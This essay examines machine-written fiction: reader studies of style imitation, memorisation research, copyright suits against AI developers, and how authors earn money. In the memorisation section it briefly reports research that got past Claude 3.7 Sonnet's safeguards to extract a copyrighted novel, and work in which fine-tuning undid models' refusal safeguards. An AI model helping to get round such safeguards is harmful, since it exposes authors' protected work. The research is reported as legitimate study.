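All three models in the experiment date from 2024, and newer models have surpassed them several times since. Work on generating whole novels has also advanced. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026), the start-up Pageshift Entertainment summarised about 6,000 out-of-copyright books at several levels, from a general premise down to single scenes. It then trained a model to do the reverse, expanding a request into a plan, the plan into scenes, and the scenes into the book's original text. The resulting model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus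 4.8 on writing quality, but consistency over a whole book remained a problem. The paper compares the model with other models, so it doesn't show how readers would rate its novels against published ones.

There is still little evidence of how people judge complete machine-written books. For *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a collection of generated books in several languages, university volunteers rated the writing as adequate. Two people assessed each book from five randomly chosen passages, a check the paper describes as limited. Because nobody had to read a whole book, the ratings don't show whether buyers would finish one or go on to the next in a series.

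### Writers with less fame and less text

A language model's training data includes a great deal of text by and about Hemingway. Imitation is harder when the writer barely appears in that data. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models a few samples of ordinary people's news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs, and found that the models still struggled to reproduce personal styles.

Newer models still mostly fail to match an individual writer's style. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six systems, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, on the styles of 100 Amazon reviewers whose writing was unusually consistent. They measured success with a program that places texts closer together the more likely they are to be by the same person. The program placed most of the imitations well away from the reviewers'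 own texts. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but largely by reusing the reviewers' sentences and phrases. Models did better when a reviewer's own samples were more alike, but a distinctive style made no reliable difference.

No human readers took part in that study, and a reader may accept an imitation that a forensic program rejects. Results for product reviews are also a poor guide to fiction. Still, the study suggests that prompting a model with a few samples will not help much in copying an obscure novelist closely.

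Fine-tuning may be different, because in the Chakrabarty experiment the amount an author had published made no visible difference to how well the imitation did. A novelist with four books could be nearly as easy to copy as one with twenty. Tulathimutte was an exception on style. Dhillon attributed this partly to Tulathimutte's having written only two books, which fits awkwardly with the paper's finding. Dhillon's other explanation, Tulathimutte's abrupt changes of tone and use of internet slang, seems better. However, all 30 authors whose work was used for fine-tuning had won serious critical attention, and nobody has yet run the test on a novelist with a small readership.

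### Telling readers who wrote it

Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that courts might excuse copying for training if developers prominently disclose when a machine wrote the output. Disclosure would help authors only if readers avoid text they know a machine wrote, which the experiment could not test because it was blind.

Readers rate writing lower when they believe AI was involved. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments between March 2023 and June 2024 in which 27,491 people judged identical texts under different descriptions of who had written them. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The penalty also applied to writing that a person had produced with AI help. Readers found such work less authentic, and none of the researchers'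 attempts to reduce the effect reliably worked.

Labels saying who wrote a text can change which version readers choose. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of them and asked 556 people whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version better fitted the intended style. Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. Accurate labels lowered that to 47.8%, and swapped labels, which credited GPT-4's text to Queneau, raised it to 61.5%.

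Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found that the author label had no reliable effect on ratings. They gave 254 people one of two 200-word stories and told some that an American fiction writer had written it, others that Claude had, and the rest nothing about the author. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the machine label. That gap of about 4% is close to what Raj and colleagues would predict, but the sample was too small to detect it. Stories with no author line scored lowest, which is hard to explain by a simple prejudice against machines. On average, people guessed that the human writer had spent about 148 minutes on the story and Claude 6.

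Readers' willingness to pay for a text is a separate question from how they rate it. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of people surveyed said they would pay more for creative work made by a person. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested willingness to pay with participants' own money. GPT-4 wrote a story in the manner of Jason Brown, an acclaimed short-story writer. All 654 participants read a note about Brown and were told the story was representative of his work, but half also learned that ChatGPT had written it. Halfway through the story, the researchers stopped them and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, or how many minutes of dull typing they would do, to read the ending.

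Readers who knew ChatGPT had written the story thought less of it than those who believed Brown had, especially of its authenticity and literary merit. But the two groups offered almost exactly the same amount to finish it, with a difference of 0.2 cents. Even the 37% of readers who knew about ChatGPT and said they would have paid more for a human story offered no less than similar readers who believed Brown had written it.

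This test is the closest anyone has come to putting a machine in place of a particular writer, and it should worry novelists more than the ratings do. But the readers had only pennies at stake and were already halfway through a story they hadn't chosen. Someone deciding whether to spend $15 and a week of evenings on a book may care more about who wrote it.

### Shy Girl

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. It gathered good early reviews and thousands of Goodreads ratings before readers began to complain that it read like the work of a machine, according to The Washington Times (2026). Hachette, one of the largest publishers in the United States, had scheduled an American edition for May 2026. In March it cancelled that edition, a day after the *New York Times* presented it with evidence of AI use, and withdrew the British one, which had sold 1,800 copies.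 The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that the *Times* thought this was apparently the first commercial novel a major publisher had pulled over evidence of AI use.

Ballard denies writing the book with AI. She says that someone who edited the self-published version used AI, and that she is seeking legal action, according to 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *WIRED* report. Pangram estimated that about 78% of the text was AI-generated.

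The German publisher Rowohlt gave undisclosed AI use as its reason for cancelling a novel by Thélyson Orélien, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). The case shows that disclosure can matter a great deal to a publisher. It is less clear what the case shows about readers, since many of them liked the book before they suspected anything, and nobody knows how it would have sold if it had been labelled from the start. People may be angrier when they are fooled about AI use than when they are told about it.

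Enforcement is likely to catch the clumsier cases. The AI detector Pangram, which flagged *Shy Girl*, classified as human 97% of the excerpts written by fine-tuned models in the Chakrabarty experiment. A writer who used no AI also has no accepted way to prove it. Andrea Bartz, a novelist and named plaintiff in the case against Anthropic, told *WIRED* she had feared a witch-hunt almost as soon as the *Shy Girl* story broke.

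### The stylist and the series writer

A famous stylist such as Atwood may be the easiest kind of writer to imitate, but she perhaps also has the best protection. A model can copy her style for the price of a few hardbacks, but the seller cannot put her name on the result, and readers who want the new Atwood will notice that this isn't it. She could lose sales when readers want something similar between her books, or when people who would have discovered her find a cheap imitation first. Human imitators could always have taken readers from her in this way, but they could produce only a small number of imitations. The evidence so far gives no reason to expect a large loss while her name stays attached to her own work, though Abel and Johnson's result is a reason for caution.

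A stranger can't lawfully use the characters from a writer's long romance or thriller series, but her readers may be content with, say, another small-town romance by someone else. They don't need a close copy of her prose, and prompting a model is enough to make general readers lean towards its writing on quality. Books in these genres often appear under pen names that give a buyer no information about the author. Entangled Text reports that Coral Hart, a romance novelist who says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names, advises other writers not to disclose their use of it. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) quotes her as having found that the Kindle shop's algorithm favours people who publish at least monthly.

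On balance, series writers look more exposed, which agrees with Chhabria's guess about typical romances and spy novels. The evidence is indirect, because the 30 authors in the fine-tuning round are mostly literary writers and none is known mainly for series fiction. Models have also done worst at keeping a cast of characters consistent over many volumes, although a person who steers them, as Hart does, can make up for much of that.

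### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would use whole novels and real purchases. A novelist with an established series could take part just before her next book came out. Researchers would recruit several thousand buyers of the earlier books and show them an online shop where they would spend their own money.

One group would see her new novel in a shop among ordinary competing titles. Each of the other groups would see the same shop with one more new novel, which would have its own characters. That novel would come from a model fine-tuned on her books, the same model without that fine-tuning, a model trained on no copyrighted books, or a human ghostwriter imitating her. An editor would spend the same number of hours on each added novel. Within each group the researchers would vary the price and whether the page said that a machine wrote the book.

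The harm to the writer should be measured by how many fewer copies of her novel people buy when the machine's novel is on the page too. Sales of the machine's book alone would overstate her loss, because some of its buyers would otherwise have bought nothing or a different romance. If her sales fell only when the machine's book was much cheaper, price would explain the loss more than style would. If they fell only when the page did not say that a machine wrote the other book, a labelling rule would protect her. If the model trained on no copyrighted books reduced her sales as much as the one fine-tuned on hers, Chhabria's theory would give her no claim for the loss.

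The researchers would then have to wait to see whether readers who tried the imitation went back to her for the next volume, which matters more than a single sale to someone who lives on a series. The sample must also be large because, as the small label studies show, a shift of a few percentage points would be undetectable among 250 people but could still leave her unable to make a living.

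## What a machine imitation takes from the writer's own books

A novelist who proved that a machine-written book had reduced her sales would still have to connect the loss to what the developer did with her own books. If the machine-written book contains some of her protected expression, she has an ordinary infringement claim, and a single copy is enough to support it. If nobody could have made the book without copying her novels, she can attribute the loss to that copying. Her argument depends entirely on scale only when neither is true.

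### Passages a model can repeat

Language models sometimes repeat their training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. OpenAI describes it as a side effect of pretraining. Models memorise passages that appear hundreds of times on the internet, such as the Gettysburg Address. They can also memorise a much-quoted page of a novel, because pretraining doesn't distinguish copyrighted text from text that anyone may copy. OpenAI removes duplicates, trains its models to refuse, and filters their output as a last check. The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a blunter account from an OpenAI presentation, in which the training objective made its "models want to regurgitate" what they had trained on.

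In the New York case, the authors' expert, Shawn Shan, tried to extract the text of the 212 books from OpenAI's models. He gave the models passages hundreds of words long, had them continue the text about 5.3 million times, and looked for matches of at least 30 words. He recovered 437 passages from 43 of the books, according to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026), a news item from a company that sells writing software. Roughly one attempt in 190 worked. The longest passage was 1,899 words of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6% of the novel, and OpenAI points out that Amazon's free Kindle sample includes those pages. Only two other passages exceeded 300 words, both also by Martin.

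Ordinary users hardly ever receive such passages. According to Microsoft, Shan searched 8.2 million conversations with its assistant, Copilot, and found 24 responses with a 30-word match. He found nothing from 202 of the 212 books. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 14 passages, the longest 122 words. The authors found 31 in a sample of 108 million.

Shan's extraction tests measure what the models retained, while the logs measure what people see. The logs probably matter more for fair use, because in the Google Books case the Second Circuit considered how much of a book the public could get at. Sag likewise told Judge Stein to assess how transformative the training was by outputs "under realistic conditions". The extraction tests matter more to the claim that the model itself is a copy of the books. Microsoft calls memorisation "something of a misnomer", arguing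 that researchers observe only the outputs and the model holds only numbers. A Munich court took the opposite view in November 2025, holding that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics that simple prompts could bring out. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had brought the suit, and OpenAI could still appeal.

Researchers have extracted far more from some other models. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had learned 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token pieces of it at least half the time. The figure was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got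 around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and obtained nearly the whole of the same Harry Potter novel. GPT-4.1 stopped after reproducing about 4% of it.

Memorisation therefore depends heavily on a book's fame, because people quote Harry Potter online far more often than Kadrey's novel. General models have usually kept almost none of the sentences of a romance writer with a modest following, the kind of writer Chhabria thought most exposed to dilution.

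Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text that its safeguards otherwise block. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and two other models to expand plot summaries into full prose. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning set, from prompts that described the scenes but quoted none of the text. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led to the reproduction of passages by more than 30 other authors, while fine-tuning on machine-written text led to almost none. The researchers infer that the models had stored the books during pretraining and that fine-tuning on real literature undid the safeguards.

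The fine-tuned models in the reader experiment, a study that shared two researchers with this one, Chakrabarty and Ginsburg, had a very similar task: turning a summary into prose in an author's style. So a company that fine-tunes a model on a famous novelist and sells the output as an imitation of her style may also be selling some of her sentences, perhaps without knowing it. She could sue over those sentences without making any argument about scale.

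### Second-hand phrases

A generated novel may also borrow wording in pieces too short for Shan's 30-word test to detect. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, looked for such pieces in self-published genre fiction on Amazon. They ran each book's full text through the detector Pangram and compared bestsellers it classified as more than 25% machine-written with bestsellers in which it found no machine text.

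The researchers then measured how much of each book consisted of rare expressions, which they defined as strings of at least five words that occur in no more than five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a 4.7-trillion-token snapshot of the internet. These limits screen out common phrases. The researchers excluded the book they were testing from the index.

Among the 50 top earners in each group, rare expressions made up 45.0% of the text in the machine-written books and 37.7% in the others. The gap shrank to 4.3 percentage points among the top 200. In a comparison set of 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes, the share was 19.1%.

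Among the machine-written books, a book that earned ten times as much as another had a borrowed share about 7.6 points higher on average. Among books with no machine text, there was no clear relationship between earnings and borrowing, although the difference between the two trends was only marginally significant.

The examples are similes and bodily reactions. One machine-written book contains "The question circled his mind like a vulture", and another has a stomach "flip-flopping like a fish out of water". No one could win an infringement suit over either phrase, because American copyright does not protect short phrases and a writer can easily come up with a vulture simile independently. The 37.7% among the books with no machine text suggests that writers of popular genre fiction often use the same images. The researchers acknowledge that the books in which the phrases first appeared may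 not have had human authors either.

They also say that their measure cannot trace a passage to a particular title or establish that anyone copied it. It does support the weaker claim that successful machine-written novels contain more second-hand wording than their rivals. If that wording came from the training books, thousands of authors each supplied a little of it. That would not help an author who wants to sue over her own book, but it fits the many small takings that supporters of the dilution theory describe.

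Pangram may also have put some of the closest imitations in the wrong group. In the reader experiment, it labeled nearly all the excerpts from fine-tuned models as human writing. This study used a newer version, but it could still have labeled a novel written by a model fine-tuned on one author as having no machine text.

### Retold plots and planned sequels

A search for matching words also misses an output that retells a book's story in new sentences. The authors' claim over ChatGPT's plot summaries concerns such retellings. When Judge Stein let that claim go forward, he also held that the authors had adequately alleged that OpenAI actually copied their text, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). Earlier in 2025, the companies had objected that the combined suit widened the case with new allegations, as Smith notes in *OpenAI Gets Denied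 Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*.

OpenAI now answers mainly that the summaries do no harm. It describes them as short accounts of the plot and main characters, like those on Wikipedia and Goodreads, to which the authors have apparently never objected. Martin's own website links to chapter-by-chapter summaries of some of his books. It is hard to imagine a reader who wants Jonathan Franzen's 576-page *The Corrections* settling for a synopsis. These are good points about lost sales, but they are much less relevant to similarity, since a summary can take protected expression without reducing the author's sales.

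The authors also complain that ChatGPT will outline a sequel, which is closer to imitation. Someone who asks for the next volume of Martin's series in his manner wants his characters, kingdoms and unfinished plots. A model that writes it has taken protected expression even if every sentence is new. OpenAI says there is no evidence that such outlines have hurt any book. It adds that Judge Stein can find the training fair without deciding whether a particular output infringes. By that argument, OpenAI could win on training and still face claims over what ChatGPT writes about Westeros.

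### The line in European law

People who imitate a style may also take more than style without noticing. *Copyrighting Style?*, an article about EU law on the website of the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), accepts that copyright should not protect style. But it argues that some of what people call style imitation is already non-literal copying, which reproduces protected expression without reproducing the words. The article applies this to AI outputs and to fashion "dupes", cheap lookalikes of luxury designs, and concludes that the EU's existing rules are enough to tell inspiration from infringement.

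Those rules come largely from the EU's Court of Justice. In Infopaq (2009), the court held that even an eleven-word extract from a newspaper article could be protected if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation. In a December 2025 case about furniture, it said that infringement depends on whether a work's creative elements reappear recognisably in the later one, and that a similar overall impression is not decisive.

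Suppose a novel consists of letters from a lighthouse keeper to his dead brother, each of which opens with the weather and breaks off before the news he meant to give. A user asks a model for something in that novelist's style and receives letters from a railway signalman to his dead sister, which also open with the weather and break off before the news. The letter form and the lonely narrator are ideas, but the combination of all these choices arguably belongs to one book, and a court could find that the model had reproduced it. If the model had instead given the signalman the novelist's dry, clipped sentences and an entirely different story, it would have taken only her style.

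American courts could reach the same result by looking for substantial similarity in the protected elements, so the European argument is closer to American law than it sounds. Under either approach, a novelist must point to a particular work, which she cannot do if the imitation combines habits that run through twenty of her books.

EU law also has an exception for pastiche, but it matters only when an imitator has taken something protected, so imitating style alone doesn't need it. A 2001 directive allows member states to permit caricature, parody and pastiche, and a 2019 directive requires them to do so for material that users upload to content-sharing platforms. What counts as pastiche is disputed. In June 2025 Nicholas Emiliou, an Advocate General whose opinions advise the Court of Justice but don't bind it, proposed that a pastiche must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from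 it, and be meant to be recognised as an imitation. Proust's retellings of the diamond scandal would easily meet that definition. A generated thriller that reuses a novelist's protected scenes under an invented name probably would not, because the seller hopes nobody will recognise the scenes.

### Taking one novelist out of the data

If the output takes nothing protected by copyright, the novelist has to rely on the earlier copying of her books. One way to test how much they contributed is to imagine the developer deleting every copy of her twenty romances and training the same model again.

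Deleting her books would remove very little of the training data. At about 121,000 tokens a book, the average in Yang and Jin's collection, her life's work comes to about 2.4 million tokens, or about one part in seven million of an 18-trillion-token training set. Microsoft similarly says that a single author supplies only an infinitesimal fraction of the tokens. A user who asked the new model for a small-town romance would presumably get one as good as before, because the model would have learned the genre from thousands of other romances. The flow of genre fiction would continue, and she would still lose income.

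Deleting a writer's books from the training data would probably make a model worse at imitating her by name, but how much worse depends on how famous she is. The data would still include reviews of a celebrated novelist's work, interviews with her, quoted passages and fan fiction. OpenAI gives the example of a model that associates "frodo baggins" with a hobbit and a magic ring after training on thousands of reviews, blog posts and short excerpts. A model learns almost nothing about an obscure writer even with her books in the data, and a user who wants her voice has to paste in sample pages either way. Deletion would presumably make the most difference to writers in between, who are known well enough for their books to be in the data several times but are seldom quoted elsewhere.

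The reader experiment offers some indirect evidence that having a novelist's books in the training data did not make a model good at imitating her on request. The 50 authors imitated in it were famous enough that the models' pretraining data very likely included their books, or long passages from them, yet trained readers still preferred the students' imitations to those from prompted models.

Fine-tuning on the novelist's complete works succeeded where prompting failed, and it depends almost entirely on her books, since without them there is nothing to fine-tune on. A rival could perhaps fine-tune on five writers who resemble her and win over many of her readers without copying a page of hers, though nobody seems to have tested this. Memorisation research raises the possibility that fine-tuning works partly by releasing what the model stored during pretraining. If so, the pretraining copies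 of her books contribute more to a fine-tuned imitation than the failure of prompting suggests.

Deleting all copyrighted novels at once would be a much harsher test, and it is the one Chhabria had in mind. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of openly licensed or out-of-copyright text and trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it. The models performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size. This is good evidence that a developer can build a working language model without unlicensed books, but not that such a model could write commercial fiction, because the comparison models date from 2023 and the tests did not involve writing novels. Much of the fiction in such a collection is about a century old. A model trained on it might write a competent country-house mystery but struggle with a romance that begins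 on a dating app. A developer could fill that gap by licensing some recent novels or paying people to write them.

### "No particular need"

The thought experiment seems to favour developers, since it suggests that no single book made a difference. In Concord v. Anthropic, music publishers have used that argument against the developer.

In April 2026, Anthropic moved for summary judgment in the music publishers' lawsuit over song lyrics. According to PayAuthors' case summary *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic said that the lyrics had entered its training data as part of ordinary web text, among billions of other works, and that any user who prompts Claude for a lyric is the one who infringes. It also said that many of the outputs the publishers complained of came from prompts by the publishers' own agents.

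PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) describes the publishers' reply in August to Anthropic's position that it had no particular need for their lyrics. They argue that under the Supreme Court's decision in Warhol a copier must justify taking the particular work, and that Anthropic's position is an admission that it cannot. They add that Claude's usefulness for coding or drug research has nothing to do with song lyrics, and that Anthropic copied whole lyrics so that Claude could produce them, along with adaptations and machine-made replacements.

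The Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs make the same argument in New York. They say OpenAI could have built a model that recommends parks and writes code without training on *A Game of Thrones* or Stacy Schiff's biography of Cleopatra. They also have a precedent from Judge Stein, who is hearing their case. In Byrne v. BBC (2001), which concerned the BBC's use of a copyrighted song in a broadcast about Irish politics, he wrote that "equally informative non-infringing alternatives" would count against the BBC under the first fair use factor.

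OpenAI quotes the best answer to this, Alsup's earlier argument that if a developer reasonably needs an enormous number of works, using any one of them is about as reasonable as using another. The authors reply that needing a great deal of text doesn't explain why it had to include copyrighted books when older books were free to use. Developers would have to show that the free material was not enough, and the Common Pile results suggest that whether it was enough depends on what the model is for.

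Each side therefore has a claim that helps it under one factor and hurts it under another. A developer who says that a book contributed nothing can use that to dispute lost sales, but has also admitted that it could have left the book out. An author who says that OpenAI didn't need her book has to explain how copying it hurt her. The authors argue that OpenAI could build a general assistant without their books, but that the books were valuable for teaching it to write prose that competes with theirs. This is consistent if they can prove that the books improved the prose. Microsoft replies that a book's value for training doesn't strengthen its author's claim. It compares training to a class in which a professor explains perspective with a few lines by Wallace Stevens. The students learn more from that poem than from a worse one, and the teaching is just as fair. The comparison leaves out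 competition, because the students won't publish thousands of poems that compete with Stevens's.

Anthropic's argument also suits lyrics better than novels. If the company collected lyrics by accident along with web pages, it can plausibly say that it never wanted them. It can't say that about the books, which Alsup found it had selected for the quality of their writing. Lyrics are also easier for a model to memorise, because they are short and appear on many websites. A fan who asks a chatbot for the words of a song and gets them has received the whole work, while almost nobody gets a whole novel that way.

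The judge in the music case, Eumi Lee, called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" at a hearing and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The categories matter because copyright plainly covers a verbatim lyric, while a new song in the same mood raises the same problem as a generated romance. PayAuthors' October summaries record no ruling.

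### Tracing an output back

Courts could avoid part of this argument if someone could identify which books shaped a given story, but neither of the two existing methods quite does that.

One way to trace what a model took from a writer's books is to look for shared wording. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches a model's training data for strings of words that also occur in its output. Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted this kind of search for their study of rare phrases. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model got them from that passage, and a search for shared words will not detect a borrowed rhythm or tone. Outsiders can use such a tool only on models whose developers have published the training data, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not done.

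The other method estimates how a model's output would change if a particular training passage had counted for more. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic used it in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* and found that the influence on an output was usually spread over many passages. In larger models the influential passages tended to share the output's theme, while in small ones they mostly shared its words. If the same holds for fiction, a generated romance is influenced slightly by each of a great many romances. A novelist could in principle learn her share of the influence, but a share as small as a ten-millionth would not help her much in court.

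Microsoft argues against licensing by saying that there is no settled way to value any one piece of training data. This problem nearly disappears in fine-tuning, because the developer has a record of the few books used, and one author may have written all of them.

### Where one book is enough

The table sets out how much scale has to do in five situations, for a novelist who has published a series of thrillers.

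| What happens | What it takes from her | Does it depend on copying her books? | Does her claim need scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer downloads her novel from a pirate library | The whole book | The download is the copying | No |
| A chatbot repeats her pages or continues her series with her characters | Protected expression | Almost always | No |
| A company fine-tunes a model on her novels and sells thrillers to her readers | Style, and perhaps some memorised sentences | Yes | Hardly |
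| A user asks a general chatbot for a new story in her manner | Style | Partly | Usually |
| A user asks for a thriller and names nobody | The habits of the genre | Hardly at all | Entirely |

If Judge Stein follows Alsup and treats the download as a separate use, the novelist can challenge the pirated copies without arguing about scale. If he follows Chhabria, who judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, she will have to argue about training again. Her claim over infringing outputs doesn't depend on the size of the market, though she may still have to argue over whether the user who typed the prompt or the company that runs the model made the copy.

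The company that fine-tuned a model on her books copied all of them to win over her readers, much as Ross used Westlaw's headnotes to win over Westlaw's subscribers. Two good imitations a year might cost her more sales than ten thousand generated thrillers that imitate no one in particular, so she doesn't need to show that the market was flooded. The low cost of fine-tuning matters only because it makes such companies possible. But if the imitations contain none of her protected expression, she still has to persuade a court that sales lost to lawful books can count under the fourth fair-use factor. Those who think imitation is lawful at any scale reject that claim whether she has lost her readers to one book or a million. Her better facts make it easier to prove the harm and trace it to the copying, but they don't resolve that legal disagreement.

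In the last row, the novelist has to rely on both the number of works the developer copied, because leaving out hers alone would have changed nothing, and the number of texts users produce, because she didn't lose her readers to any single generated thriller.

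## How writers are paid and where cheap imitation can reach their income

A thriller writer who loses readers to generated books may lose money at once, years later or not at all, depending on how she is paid. If her royalties haven't yet covered her publisher's advance, a lost sale costs her nothing for now. On Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, her income can fall even if she keeps all her readers.

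### What writers earn

The latest large income surveys of authors in the United States and Britain cover the years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Authors Guild (2023) asked 5,699 published American authors about their income in 2022. In Britain, CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, sent a survey to 60,000 authors in February 2022 for the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects copying fees for writers. It asked about the tax years 2019/20 and 2020/21.

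| Group | Median income from books | Median income from all writing-related work |
|---|---|---|
| US, all published authors | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| US, full-time authors | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| US, full-time, romance | $31,725 | $37,000 |
| US, full-time, mystery and thriller | $10,000 | $15,010 |
| US, full-time, literary fiction | $5,000 | $13,500 |
| UK, authors who spend at least half their working time writing | not given | £7,000 (self-employed writing) |

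Incomes are also very unequal. In CREATe's survey, the top tenth of authors earned about 47% of the total. Breed, in *What the 2025 indie author income survey actually says*, reports that 44% of 1,346 self-published authors earned $100 a month or less, while 8% earned more than $10,000. Breed warns that the respondents chose to take part, and that the income figures don't show how much writers spent on advertising.

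British writers' incomes were falling long before chatbots appeared. The median in CREATe's surveys fell by 60% after inflation between 2006 and 2022. In the US, by contrast, authors' median book income grew 9% in real terms between 2018 and 2022, with all of the growth among full-time authors, according to Publishers Weekly's *Author Incomes Post Small Gains* (2023). Established self-publishers did best, with the median for full-timers who had been publishing since at least 2018 rising from $13,700 to $24,000. Many of them write the romances and thrillers that Judge Chhabria thought most exposed to dilution, so the group with the most to lose was earning more just before the models arrived.

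Nobody has yet published a comparable median for later years. In September 2026, ALCS's *Our response to the Freelancer Champion appointments* (2026) still cited the 2022 survey as its most recent research on earnings. The official American series, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* (2026), runs to 2025 but covers only writers who earn a wage or salary, and hardly any novelists do.

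### Advances and royalties

A traditional publisher usually pays an advance, which the writer keeps even if the book fails, and holds back royalties until they have covered it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novelist gets a $10,000 advance and an 8% royalty on an $18 paperback, or $1.44 a copy. She receives nothing more until the book has sold about 6,900 copies. If imitations cut its sales from 6,000 to 5,000, the publisher bears the whole loss. The novelist loses income later, when the publisher offers her less for the next book because of those sales.

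This delay makes the harm hard to prove in court. Meta's expert in Kadrey found no effect of Llama 3 on the authors' sales over a short period. Even a long study of one novelist's royalties might miss the harm, because it would appear as a smaller advance in a contract she signed two years later. Publishers also cut advances for many other reasons.

An author's bargaining position can weaken even if she loses no sales, since her publisher only has to believe that it could replace her more cheaply. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports the novelist Tracy Chevalier's prediction that publishers would almost inevitably choose AI novels if these cost less to produce, since there would be no author to pay.

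Almost half of the authors CREATe surveyed had never received an advance. Buy-out contracts, under which a writer gives up later payments in return for a fee, rose in frequency from 25% to 32% between the last two surveys. A writer on a buy-out has no royalties for imitators to reduce, but their competition can lower her next fee. She may also have signed away the right to license the work for training language models.

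### Self-published books

A lost sale affects a self-published writer's income within weeks. Amazon pays her 70% of the price of an ebook that costs between $2.99 and $9.99, and 35% outside that range. A $4.99 romance therefore earns her about $3.49, less a small delivery charge. If she cuts the price to 99 cents to match AI-generated romances, she earns about 35 cents a copy and needs about ten times as many buyers to earn the same. Cheap competition can therefore cost her a lot even when her readers stay loyal, if she lowers her price in response.

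A writer can also lose visibility. Amazon ranks books largely by recent sales, so a few lost sales lower her book's rank, fewer shoppers see it and she loses more sales. *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study that found thousands of self-published books on Amazon that were at least half machine-written. These compete with her book for the same places on the page.

A close imitation of one writer's style would be most useful to a seller in advertising. Amazon auctions advertising space, and sellers can bid to appear when a shopper searches for a particular author's name. A seller can therefore place a novel that imitates an author's style next to her own books without printing her name on it. The author then has to outbid the seller for ads on searches for her own name. The Authors Guild's medians measure income before expenses, so they would not show the loss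 to a writer who kept her sales by doubling her spending on advertising.

A writer's best protection is probably a way to reach readers without going through a retailer, such as an email newsletter. Authors in the Guild's survey put newsletters among their three most effective kinds of marketing, along with discounts and subscription programmes such as Kindle Unlimited. Large numbers of generated books can weaken the last two.

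### A share of a common fund

Kindle Unlimited subscribers pay a monthly fee to read as many of the enrolled books as they like. Most of the books are self-published, partly because Amazon doesn't let authors sell an enrolled ebook anywhere else. Amazon pays the authors out of a monthly fund, in proportion to the pages subscribers read. It uses its own standardised page count and pays only the first time a subscriber reads a page.

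Amazon decides the size of the fund and announces it after the month has ended. It publishes no formula and promises no rate per page. In July 2015, the first month of payment by the page, the fund was about $11.5 million and paid just under 0.6 cents a page. By 2024 it was around $50 million a month, and the rate was usually between 0.4 and 0.5 cents. Those figures imply that reading grew more than fivefold while the fund grew a little over fourfold. Amazon has raised the fund roughly in step with reading, but it has no obligation to continue.

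Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fund is $50 million and subscribers read 10 billion pages in a month. Each page earns 0.5 cents, so a writer with 1 million pages read gets $5,000. The table shows her income if AI books then enter the program, first with the fund fixed at $50 million and then with Amazon adding enough to keep paying 0.5 cents a page.

| What the AI books do | Her pages | All pages | Her income, fixed fund | Her income, growing fund |
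|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 million | 10 billion | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Add 1 billion pages of new reading | 1 million | 11 billion | $4,545 | $5,000 |
| Take a tenth of every writer's reading | 900,000 | 10 billion | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Do both | 900,000 | 11 billion | $4,091 | $4,500 |

When AI books only add new reading, the writer loses $455 but no readers. The loss doesn't depend on the AI books' style or genre. A billion extra pages of generated cookery books would reduce her income as much as a billion pages of romances in her own style. Amazon could cancel the loss by adding $5 million to the fund. This would be easy if the new reading came from new subscribers, who bring in new fees. If existing subscribers read more, they pay the same fee, so Amazon would have to accept a smaller profit or pay less per page.

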